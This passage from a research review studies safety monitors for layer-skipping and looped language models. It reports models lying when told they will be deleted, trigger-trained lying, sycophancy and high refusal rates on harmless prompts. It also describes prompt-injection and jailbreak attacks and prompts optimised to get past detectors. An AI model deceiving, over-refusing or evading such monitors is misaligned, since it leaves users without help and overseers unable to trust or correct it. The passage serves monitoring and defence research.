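Most of the loss of safety came from skipping layers while the model processed the prompt. Restoring those layers only at that stage made harmful answers much rarer, but it also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the safe prompts.

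They then restored one layer at a time, so each test added at most one layer per token. With no layer restored, the unsafe rate on the test prompts was 50.0 percent. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during reading lowered it to 21.9 percent, restoring layer 23 lowered it to 46.9 percent, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring some other layers increased the rate. These percentages match 16, 7 and 15 out of 32 prompts, so the small differences may be chance, but the drop at layers 18 and 20 is large. The unsafe rate therefore depends on which layers run as well as how many, and a count of layers measures only the second.

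Here too, the model did not always refuse prompts that a probe could identify as harmful. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classed the prompt as harmful but the model still gave a harmful answer. Changing whether the model ran a single later layer sometimes reversed a refusal, although 170 of the refusals tested this way stayed the same. A monitor that uses a probe may therefore flag requests that the model fails to refuse.

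Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found a similar separation in ordinary models that run all their layers, where harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in some late layers, so a prompt can activate one without the other. The harmfulness direction could also become active while the model was writing harmful content, even if the prompt had not activated it. Training models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs cut the average jailbreak success rate by a factor of about 4.7 and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

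Li and Harris instead trained the router. Whenever its choices led to an unsafe answer, they changed its decisions at one layer, generated the answer again and looked for the tokens responsible. They then trained the router to prefer the changes that had made answers safe, including some that skipped a layer it had previously run. The resulting model gave unsafe answers on WildJailbreak 30.2 percent of the time, less often than FlexiDepth but far more often than the full model. It refused 4 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with FlexiDepth's 12 percent. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU was lower, at 58.8 percent against 65.5.

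Total computation depends heavily on the length of the answer. On WildJailbreak, the full Llama model used about 4.0 trillion operations per response, while FlexiDepth used 7.1 trillion and the safety-trained router used 5.3 trillion. The full model ran every layer but wrote only 123 tokens on average, compared with 358 for FlexiDepth and 252 for the safety-trained router, probably because it refused more often and refusals are short. A monitor that added up computation over whole responses would mostly detect long answers.

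### Training at random depths

Standard safety training adjusts only the prediction after the last loop, so nothing requires the model to refuse when it stops earlier. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) found a related weakness in models that take images as input. Their responses were less safe when the image features came from an earlier layer of the image encoder, and the paper proposed safety training layer by layer.

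Azizi and colleagues trained looped models on the output of a randomly chosen loop for each example. They fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B this way with LoRA, using 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 mathematics problems. They trained a second version on the same data, but only on the output of the last loop.

| Training | Loops | Harmful prompts that got real help | Harmless prompts refused | Word problems solved |
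|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| None added | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 70.0% |
| None added | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 78.3% |
| Last loop only | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 31.7% |
| Last loop only | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% |
| Last loop only | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 80.0% |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| Random loop | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 66.7% |
| Random loop | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 78.3% |

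With both methods, the model almost never helped with harmful prompts at any depth. When it ran only one or two loops, the model trained with random loops refused far fewer harmless prompts than the one trained with the last loop only. The result held when Azizi and colleagues repeated the training from three random starts. At one loop, the refusal gap was between 0.37 and 0.52 with random loops and between 0.02 and 0.12 with the last loop only. Even so, a model that refuses more than half of harmless requests is of little use, and the training also lowered accuracy on word problems at one loop.

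When Huginn was trained only on the last loop, it gave real help with 19.4 percent of harmful prompts at 4 loops and 3.1 percent at its full 32. With random-depth training, the figure stayed at or below 4.0 percent at every depth tested, but at one loop the model refused harmful and harmless prompts about equally often. From four loops upward, the version trained only on the last loop was slightly better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

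Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from a similar approach. They trained Ouro on pairs of better and worse responses and averaged the training loss over all four loops, which has much the same effect as picking loops at random. Jailbreaks then succeeded 21.9 percent of the time on the smaller model, compared with 21.1 percent when training used only the last loop's loss. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the choice of loops in Azizi and colleagues' tests mainly affected how often the model refused harmless prompts, and Wang and colleagues did not report that rate for this method.

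Their own remedy, SafeBridge, gives each loop after the first its own small set of parameters, so training can adjust one loop with less effect on the others. It also carries the stream from the second loop directly to a later one, and gives extra weight in training to whichever loop is doing worst. Averaged over all depths, the jailbreak success rate fell from 50.4 percent in the released model to 4.6 percent in the smaller Ouro, and from 65.7 to 9.9 percent in the larger. With SafeBridge, the smaller model refused 52 percent of safe XSTest prompts at two loops but 6 percent at four, so an operator would still have to test it at every depth it might run.

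## Detecting attack prompts from layer-by-layer predictions

The number of loops a model runs barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but this count leaves out most of what happens before the model answers. A lens gives a prediction at every layer, and an attack could disturb the sequence of predictions without changing how much depth the model uses. Several groups have built attack detectors on this or related ideas.

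### How a trajectory detector works

A trajectory detector learns what normal prompts look like, so it needs no examples of attacks. It works in three steps:

1. Run normal prompts through the model and use a lens to record the prediction at every layer. For a question with four answer options in a 32-layer model, recording the log probability of each option gives 128 numbers per prompt. These numbers are the prompt's trace.
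2. Fit a statistical model of how normal traces vary.
3. Compute the trace of each new prompt, and flag the prompt if its trace is too far from the normal ones.

The table shows an invented six-layer network that answers a yes-or-no question. The lead is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lead on normal prompts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
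| Lead on a new prompt | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

In both rows "yes" leads from the first layer to the last, so the prediction depth is 1. But from layer 4 onward the new prompt's lead is three times the usual size, so a detector would flag it because of the shape of its trace rather than its depth. Another prompt might be flagged because its answer changes unusually late, which would reflect depth too. The detector's score is not enough to tell these cases apart.

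Two standard outlier-detection methods are common in this work. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the normal traces at random values of randomly chosen entries, and an unusual trace ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The local outlier factor compares a trace's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. If normal traces lie about 1 unit from their nearest neighbours and a new trace lies 8 units from its nearest neighbours, its factor is about 8.

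### Planted instructions in multiple-choice questions

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tried such detectors on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model processes. They had Pythia-12B answer questions from nine multiple-choice tasks. For the attacked version, they added a line telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They fitted the detectors only to normal prompts and tested them on new prompts of both kinds.

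For comparison, they also tested a detector that reads only the middle layer. It measures how far the whole stream there lies from the average for normal prompts, using a version of the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the shift in each direction by the normal variation in that direction. For example, a shift of 2 units counts as 4 in a direction where normal prompts vary by 0.5, and as 0.5 where they vary by 4.

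The table shows the AUROC on each task, with the local outlier factor as the method for both lenses.

| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | Whole stream, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
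| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With the tuned lens, detection was near-perfect on the first five tasks, which are classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A detector using only the middle layer did equally well on these, beat the tuned-lens trace on MC-TACO and SciQ, tied with it on ARC-Easy and lost only on ARC-Challenge. The middle-layer detector also uses far more data per layer, with thousands of entries compared with only a few numbers for the trace. Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two would work better than either alone.

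The attack was also crude, naming the wrong answer at the end of the prompt. It reduced the model's accuracy to zero on BoolQ, MNLI and QNLI, so it may be detectable from the output probabilities alone. Running the same outlier method on only the last layer's prediction would show how much the earlier layers add to detection.

Belrose and colleagues compared each question's prediction depth with how late in training the model learned it. On all 11 tasks, questions learned later tended to have a greater prediction depth, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. They did not test whether prediction depth could be used to detect attacks.

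### The same experiment on newer models

In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the injection experiment on GPT-2 and on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They added a tenth task, LogiQA, and used up to 1,000 questions per task for the smaller models and 200 for the largest.

On the five classification tasks, the plain logit lens averaged an AUROC of at least 0.995 in every model, about the same as the trained lenses. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the large gap found between the lenses in 2023 was probably specific to Pythia. An operator may therefore not need to train a lens for this kind of detector.

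Every lens was weak at detecting attack prompts on the knowledge tasks (the two ARC sets, SciQ and LogiQA), which lowered the averages over all ten tasks to between 0.83 and 0.92. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the trained lens scored higher than the logit lens on ARC-Easy (0.80 against 0.68) and SciQ (0.67 against 0.56). But in the 8-billion-parameter model, the logit lens had the higher average over the ten tasks.

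The weakness may come from the answer options. A classification task offers the same few words every time, such as "yes" and "no", so normal traces resemble one another and an attack stands out. In a science quiz, each question has its own options, some starting with common words and others with rare ones, so normal traces already differ a great deal. If this is right, the method would be even harder to apply to ordinary chat, which has no list of options to track.

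The repetition also suggests that the detectors don't rely on the depth at which predictions settle. In GPT-2, prediction depths from the logit lens had a rank correlation of −0.08 with those from a full tuned lens, so the two lenses gave nearly unrelated rankings of which questions took more depth. Yet detectors using them had average AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on the classification tasks. If detection depended mainly on prediction depth, at least one of the lenses would probably have done much worse.

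### Neighbours at every layer

A trace can record which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer, instead of predictions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) describes a detector that does this with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts. At every layer, the detector ranks all 1,600 references by distance from the stream at the new prompt's last token, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references.

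Suppose the detector used only the two nearest harmless references, and the five references closest to a new prompt were, in order, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless. The harmless ones rank third and fifth, so the value for that layer is their average rank, 4. If the two closest references were both harmless, the value would be 1.5. The values from all the layers form the prompt's trace, and an isolation forest fitted to harmless prompts flags unusual traces.

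The method relies on how a jailbreak prompt's closeness to harmful and harmless references changes from layer to layer. In one set of jailbreaks, prompts tended to lie closer to the harmful references at about layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the harmless ones after about layer 22. This fits the purpose of a jailbreak, which is to get the model to treat a harmful request as acceptable. The detector doesn't measure how much depth the model needs.

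Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detector's training data contained no jailbreaks. The table shows the average AUROC of the detector, the strongest competing detector for each model, and HSF, a classifier that uses only the last layer.

| Model | Neighbour ranks, all layers | Best of seven competitors | HSF, last layer only |
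|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.631 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.808 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.710 |

The neighbour-rank detector scored highest in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and its results varied less between attacks than those of most competitors. Its lowest AUROC was 0.835, for one attack on Vicuna where HSF scored 0.976.

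This is the best evidence here that following a prompt through many layers helps, but the comparison with HSF changes both the method and the number of layers. Applying the same ranking at a single layer would isolate the benefit of using several. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this when they restricted the detector to half the network. The upper half did better than the lower half and nearly as well as all the layers.

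They also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of one kind of jailbreak on Llama 2, the detector flagged 5 percent of ordinary prompts and 2 percent of these look-alikes. The detector had an advantage on the look-alikes, though, because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts came from the same collection.

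The harmful references also overlap with the test, because some of them come from AdvBench and Zhang and colleagues built all their jailbreaks from AdvBench requests. The overlap probably doesn't explain much of the result. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 when all the harmful references came from AdvBench, and 0.82 to 0.93, depending on the harmless references, when they all came from a different collection.

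### Uncertainty along the prompt

A trace can also follow predictions from token to token at a single layer, instead of from layer to layer. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also published in June, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens about 69 percent of the way up the network. They computed the entropy of the next-token prediction at every token of the prompt, then measured whether it tended to rise or fall as the prompt went on.

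Their best measure in two of the three models is the share of steps that go in the expected direction. If the entropies at five tokens are 8, 7, 7.5, 6 and 5 bits, three of the four steps fall, so the share is 0.75. Kendall's τ compares every pair of tokens instead of only neighbours. In this example, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

Entropy tended to fall for harmful prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but to rise in Gemma 7B. The method does not require training a classifier, but it needs labelled examples to determine whether harmful prompts raise or lower entropy in a given model.

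Nikolenko and colleagues compared harmful prompts from three collections with harmless prompts from two. The harmful ones are mostly direct requests, not disguised jailbreaks. The table shows the average AUROC. In the last row, the harmless prompts are ones that resemble harmful requests.

| Measure and harmless prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps, ordinary prompts | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
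| Kendall's τ, ordinary prompts | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Share of steps, look-alike prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually gave the harmless look-alike a higher score than the harmful prompt. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the measure responds to how a prompt is put together, not to whether it is harmful. Many of the harmful requests are short commands with similar grammar, which alone could produce a similar trend in entropy. The researchers did not compare the measure with prompt length, topic, ordinary probes or other simple baselines.

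The detector reads a single layer, so it uses no measure of depth. Moving from the layer at 69 percent of the network's depth to the final layer lowered the share-of-steps AUROC from 0.759 to 0.567 in Gemma, but only from 0.941 to 0.929 in Qwen. Nikolenko and colleagues reported the 69 percent layer because it did best on average in these same tests, so its figures may be slightly too favourable.

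### Attacks the model obeys and attacks it ignores

A detector that finds planted instructions may still miss the ones a model follows. In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 injection attacks and 1,000 harmless documents for each model. A judge model determined whether each response followed the planted instruction. After the researchers strengthened some of the attacks that had failed at first, Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569.

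One of the five signals comes from attention. When the model is about to answer, the signal compares the weight that selected parts of its attention give to the user's task and to the outside document. If the task gets 0.3 and the document 0.1, the score is 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.25. A higher score means that attention has shifted from the task to the document.

Three more signals are probes, each at one layer. One was trained to separate prompts with and without planted instructions. Another was trained on records of AI agents to detect whether the latest tool result contained an attack. The third was trained to identify who is speaking, and its score is high if the model's internal representation of the document resembles that of a system message. The last signal comes from a classifier applied to the words that the Jacobian lens shows, such as "injection" and "fraud". The table shows the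 AUROC against the harmless documents.

| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the document | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe trained on agent records | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Probe for who is speaking | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Probe for planted instructions | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

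The first three signals were better at finding attacks that the model obeyed, and the last two at finding attacks that it ignored. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise, and therefore reject, a blatant attack. A subtle one may produce weaker signs of recognition but influence the answer more.

The test attacks were also new for the attention signal and the probe trained on agent records. The researchers chose the attention heads using 30 normal sentences and 30 artificial attacks, and the agent records came from a separate benchmark. Both signals still had an AUROC above 0.85 on the attacks that each model obeyed. Over all attacks, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and only 0.683 on Gemma.

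None of the five signals measures depth, but they suggest a use for a layer-by-layer trace of answer probabilities. The trace shows how the model's answer develops, so it probably works best for detecting attacks that change the answer. This would fit the 2023 results, in which detection was perfect on the three tasks where the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

### What false alarms cost

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests flags 10,094 requests in total, of which only 95 are attacks.

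Zhang and colleagues report how many attacks their detector caught at several false-alarm rates. One of these attacks, GCG, adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The table applies their GCG figures to the same million requests.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Real flags | False flags | Flags to check per real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 19 | 1,000 | 54 |
| 1% | 74% | 74 | 9,999 | 136 |
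| 5% | 93% | 93 | 49,995 | 539 |
| 10% | 95% | 95 | 99,990 | 1,054 |

Zhang and colleagues report that 94 percent of flags were correct at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but half the prompts in their test were attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.2 percent of flags would be correct. The strictest threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses four attacks in five.

A detector that uses little compute could instead pass its flags to a check that uses more. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 10,094 flags, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests would remain. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors could wrongly flag the same strangely worded but harmless request.

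Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a two-stage design in *TrajGuard*. They track the stream at eight layers while the model writes its answer, and have a language model judge the text only if the risk score stays high for three tokens in a row. TrajGuard follows changes from token to token rather than from layer to layer. They report stopping 95 percent of jailbreaks on average, with a false-alarm rate below 1.5 percent.

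### Length, wording and topic

Attack prompts usually differ from normal ones in ways unrelated to the attack, and a detector can score well by picking up any of these differences. Injection adds a line of text, so the attacked prompts are longer. The strings that GCG produces look nothing like ordinary writing. Collections of harmful requests deal heavily with crime and weapons, whereas harmless collections cover topics such as recipes and homework.

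Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which a probe for planted instructions scored high, but length, position or visual appearance could explain the score. In another study they cite, probes had partly learned which dataset a prompt came from, and did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Gupta and Tembey put attacks and harmless documents into the same template, which removes differences in layout. They acknowledge that wording, length and source may still explain some of the difference between attacks that the model followed and those it did not follow.

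The injection experiments would need a different control, such as normal prompts with a harmless instruction of the same length added. The instruction could be to print the answer in capital letters. If the detector flagged these prompts as often as the attacked ones, it would be reacting to any extra instruction. For jailbreaks, suitable controls include harmless role-play and harmless requests with a meaningless string at the end. Zhang and colleagues' look-alikes control mainly for topic, so they don't show how the detector responds to odd wording.

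None of these studies compares depth alone with a probe at one layer. Belrose and colleagues compared one layer with the whole trace, which contains much more information than depth. A direct test would compute each prompt's prediction depth or settling depth, train a probe at one layer on the same data, and compare the two on kinds of attack absent from training. A second test would add depth to the probe's inputs and check whether the probe then catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

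The test would also have to include attackers who know about the monitor. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts optimised against a particular detector often got past earlier detectors and sometimes theirs. If a model can stop early, attackers can craft inputs that change the layer at which it stops.

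## Whether lies and unwritten reasoning show in the layers

A monitor also has to detect problems that start in the model itself, such as lying. Researchers usually count an answer as a lie if it is false and the model answers the same question correctly when nothing pushes it to answer falsely. This definition separates lies from mistakes but doesn't settle whether a model can intend to deceive.

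### Why a lie might take extra work

To answer honestly, a model only has to find the true answer, but to lie well it also has to suppress that answer and produce a plausible false one. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research which found that lying takes people more mental effort for this reason. A network can't suppress an answer before computing it, so the true answer should rank highest in the middle layers until the lie replaces it in a later one. Lies would then have a greater prediction depth than honest answers to the same questions, and a monitor could flag the late change.

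But a lie may not require any of this. "Sydney" is a common wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital, so a model could produce it without first computing "Canberra". A model trained to tell a particular lie may recall it as directly as a fact. A model can also prepare a lie while processing earlier tokens, which takes no extra layers at the token where it answers. Honest answers may also involve late revision when the model has to override a common mistake.

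The table shows the top token of the readout at each layer of an invented six-layer network that completes "The capital of Australia is".

| Case | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy honest answer | the | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | 2 |
| Lie that replaces the truth | the | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | 5 |
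| Direct lie | the | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | 2 |
| Honest answer that replaces a common mistake | the | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | 5 |

A monitor that flagged high prediction depths would miss the direct lie and wrongly flag the honest correction. Whether such a monitor could work depends on which of these patterns real lies follow.

### Where a lie takes shape

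Huan and colleagues studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They told the model to lie about Australia's capital and applied the logit lens. At the question mark, the late layers showed "Canberra". A chat model's prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the reply. At one of these tokens, the late layers showed several possible lies, including "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last token, the model predicted "Melbourne".

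The truth appeared before the lie, but at an earlier token, not an earlier layer of the same token. The late layers also showed candidate answers at many tokens when the model was telling the truth. At the formatting tokens, the last layer then replaced these candidates with the next piece of formatting, so a late change there is not a sign of lying.

Huan and colleagues tested which layers the model needed for lying by setting the output of the feed-forward blocks at the formatting tokens to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time. Across 200 prompts, doing this in roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The effect was largest around layer 2. The same change made little difference when the model was answering honestly.

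Blocking attention between particular tokens showed that the subject of the question reached the formatting tokens at about layer 10, and the instruction to lie reached them at about layers 11 and 12. The result reached the last token at about layer 13. Lying seemed to take extra computation here, but the model did much of it at extra tokens in the lower half of the network, which is closer to using more width than more depth. In Qwen2.5 7B, the important layers came later, from about 13 to 23 out of 28, so their position varies between models.

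The main weakness is the comparison with honest answers. Only the lying prompts contained a special instruction, so the model may use the formatting tokens to work out how to follow any unusual instruction. Telling it to answer in French, or to name the largest city instead of the capital, would test this.

An older result fits the idea of a late override better. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models a few worked examples before each question, sometimes with wrong answers. In the early layers, the readouts were about equally accurate with right and wrong examples. After a certain layer, accuracy fell steadily with the wrong ones. This was partly because attention heads in late layers copied the false answers, and removing these heads reduced the drop in accuracy. The models were imitating a pattern, though, which isn't the same as lying.

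Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim, would be a closer test because nobody tells the model to say something false. If agreement works like the copying of wrong examples, the true answer should rank above the user's claim until the late layers, where the claim overtakes it. Getting enough cases is difficult. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) put social pressure on a Qwen model, which gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it knew.

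### Changing predictions in the upper layers

*Rift* contains the most direct evidence that lies change the sequence of predictions. Nyoma trained GPT-2 to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and then to answer wrongly. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. It serves as a control because it gives the same false answers without having learned the true ones in the experiment.

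Nyoma then applied the logit lens to the upper layers and counted how many different tokens ranked first. In the invented example, layers 4 to 6 have two different top tokens for the lie that replaces the truth and one for the easy honest answer. On the 12-layer GPT-2 small, this count separated triggered lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's answers with an AUROC of 0.97.

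The count is related to depth but doesn't measure it. If "Sydney" overtook "Canberra" at layer 6 instead of layer 5, the prediction depth would rise from 5 to 6, but the count would still be 2. The honest answer that replaces a common mistake also has a count of 2.

The changes also may not be from the truth to the lie. Nyoma looked for the true answer in the middle layers and found it for only 5 to 15 percent of the lies. He thinks this is because the logit lens reads GPT-2's middle layers poorly. But the count of changes relies on the same lens, so some of them could be noise. The sample is also small. If the test used the 20 facts that Nyoma held back from training, an AUROC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about 0.09.

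Nyoma's main measure is the residual rank, which describes how widely the streams of a prompt's tokens spread out at one layer. It resembles the effective dimension that Masoomi and colleagues used to separate hard problems from easy ones. With σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … for the singular values of the matrix of streams, which give its extent along each of its main directions,

residual rank = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / (σ_1 + σ_2 + …)

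If the eight largest values add up to 90 and all the values add up to 100, the residual rank is 0.10. Nyoma averages this over the layers, so the result can't show where in the network a lie forms. In the table of results, the last column gives the naive liar's score for the GPT-2 models and the score of genuine mistakes for the others.

| Model | Honest answers | Lies | Wrong answers that are not lies |
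|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 |

Lies have the highest residual rank in every row. In Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3-mini, where Nyoma told the models to give a false answer as part of a story, each lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. But mistakes also scored higher than honest answers. In the smallest Qwen model, mistakes averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176, so part of the signal there may reflect uncertainty.

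Prompt length is a bigger problem, especially for GPT-2. A text of 12 tokens has at most 12 singular values, so at most four come after the first eight. If the trigger adds three tokens, that maximum rises to seven. The honest answers and the naive liar's answers both came from prompts without a trigger, and their scores are almost identical. The trigger alone could therefore explain much of the difference, and it might also affect the count of top tokens. As with planted instructions, a harmless trigger would be a better control.

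Nyoma controlled for length in the smallest Qwen model by padding the honest prompts with a repeated filler word. This raised the average for honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with the average for lies, 0.238. All 20 lies still scored higher than their honest counterparts. However, a repeated word probably adds less variety than the story instructions in the lying prompts, so the prompts still weren't fully comparable.

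One experiment came closer to natural lying. The models played a bluffing game in which they had to deceive the user but could choose the lie themselves. The lies again scored higher in every pair, including when the prompt told the model to hide the deception. However, the game still required deception, and it used only 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other. All the paper's tests of instructed and bluffing lies used between 11 and 40 facts per model.

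### Probes read deception best in the middle

A probe can look for deception directly rather than for signs of effort. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe at each layer to tell the two apart from the stream at the last token. Accuracy was close to 50 percent in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way up the network and fell slightly after that. The peak was below 70 percent in the models under 3 billion parameters, about 80 percent in the larger standard models, and about 90 percent in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

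If extra work in the last layers were the clearest sign of deception, we would expect the probes to do best there. The result doesn't refute the extra-work hypothesis, though, because the layer where a probe works best is not the layer where the model finishes its computation. The models were also told to write the false arguments, and the probe may detect that an argument is wrong, not that the model is deceiving anyone.

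The best layer also depends on how the prompts differ. Nyoma's probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer tested in the smallest Qwen model. All of those lies used the same story instructions, which the honest prompts lacked, so a probe could detect that difference even at a low layer. When Nyoma tested probes on a different kind of lying prompt and a different family of models, the average AUROC was 0.82.

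Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied lies told by a reasoning model under threat in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*. In the prompt, they told the model it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. A detector based on the model's internal states identified deception with 89 percent accuracy. These lies have a motive, which makes them more like the ones a monitor is meant to catch. But the prompt presents lying as the way to avoid deletion, so the detector could be picking up the threat rather than the deception.

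### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare lies with honest answers that match them in question, length, difficulty and wording, without telling the model to lie. For example, the model could play a sales assistant with a sales target but no instruction about honesty. A customer asks whether a battery lasts ten hours. Two versions of the prompt differ only in the battery life listed on the product sheet, which is ten hours in one and six in the other. If the model answers "Yes" to both, the first answer is honest and the second is a lie.

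Researchers would first ask the same question without the sales target, to check that the model reads both sheets correctly and with similar confidence. They would also need honest answers that involve a revision. For example, a third sheet could list six hours and then correct this to ten. If "Yes" settled equally late for this sheet and for the lie, the depth measure would be detecting revision in general.

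As with attack prompts, the test should compare depth against both the output probabilities and a probe at one layer, using kinds of lies that the probe was not trained on. An intervention such as patching could then show whether the lie depends on layers that the honest answer doesn't.

Such a test needs many more lies than the existing studies have used. If prediction depths have a standard deviation of 4 layers and vary independently within each pair, detecting an average difference of one layer with 80 percent probability would take about 250 pairs. At the rate of 1 lie in 27 facts that Nyoma saw under social pressure, collecting 250 lies would take about 6,750 facts. With unprompted lies this rare, false alarms would again be a major problem.

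### Lies and written reasoning

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models became more honest when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when honesty would cost a pay rise. When they had to answer at once, they favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Longer reasoning generally increased the gain in honesty. If lying takes extra work, more time to reason might have been expected to make the models lie more. Research the paper cites found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

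Deceptive choices also flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new answer or added noise to the model's internal states. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space, so small disturbances push the model out of them. This instability is another possible explanation for the changing predictions in the upper layers, since an unstable answer could change several times without requiring more computation.

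The study measured which option a model recommends, not whether the model lies. Writing more tokens is also different from using more layers for one token. The result therefore weakens the general claim that deception is the more demanding choice, but it provides little evidence about how many layers a model uses for a single false answer.

Yuan and colleagues also asked another model to read the written reasoning, with the decision cut off, and predict the choice. It identified about 97 percent of the texts that led to an honest choice but only 53 percent of those that led to a deceptive one. Random guessing would have got about half of both kinds wrong, so the model did better than chance overall, although Yuan and colleagues describe the 53 percent figure as no better than chance. In a sample with equal numbers of each, about 95 percent of the texts it classed as deceptive would have led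 to a deceptive choice. But it missed nearly half of the deceptive choices, which is a more serious problem for a monitor.

### Opaque serial depth

A model can also reason in ways that never appear in its text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much of this reasoning an architecture allows with *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a readable step. In an ordinary language model, the readable steps are the tokens.

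To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path between readable steps. For example, adding n numbers in pairs takes about log2 n operations in sequence.

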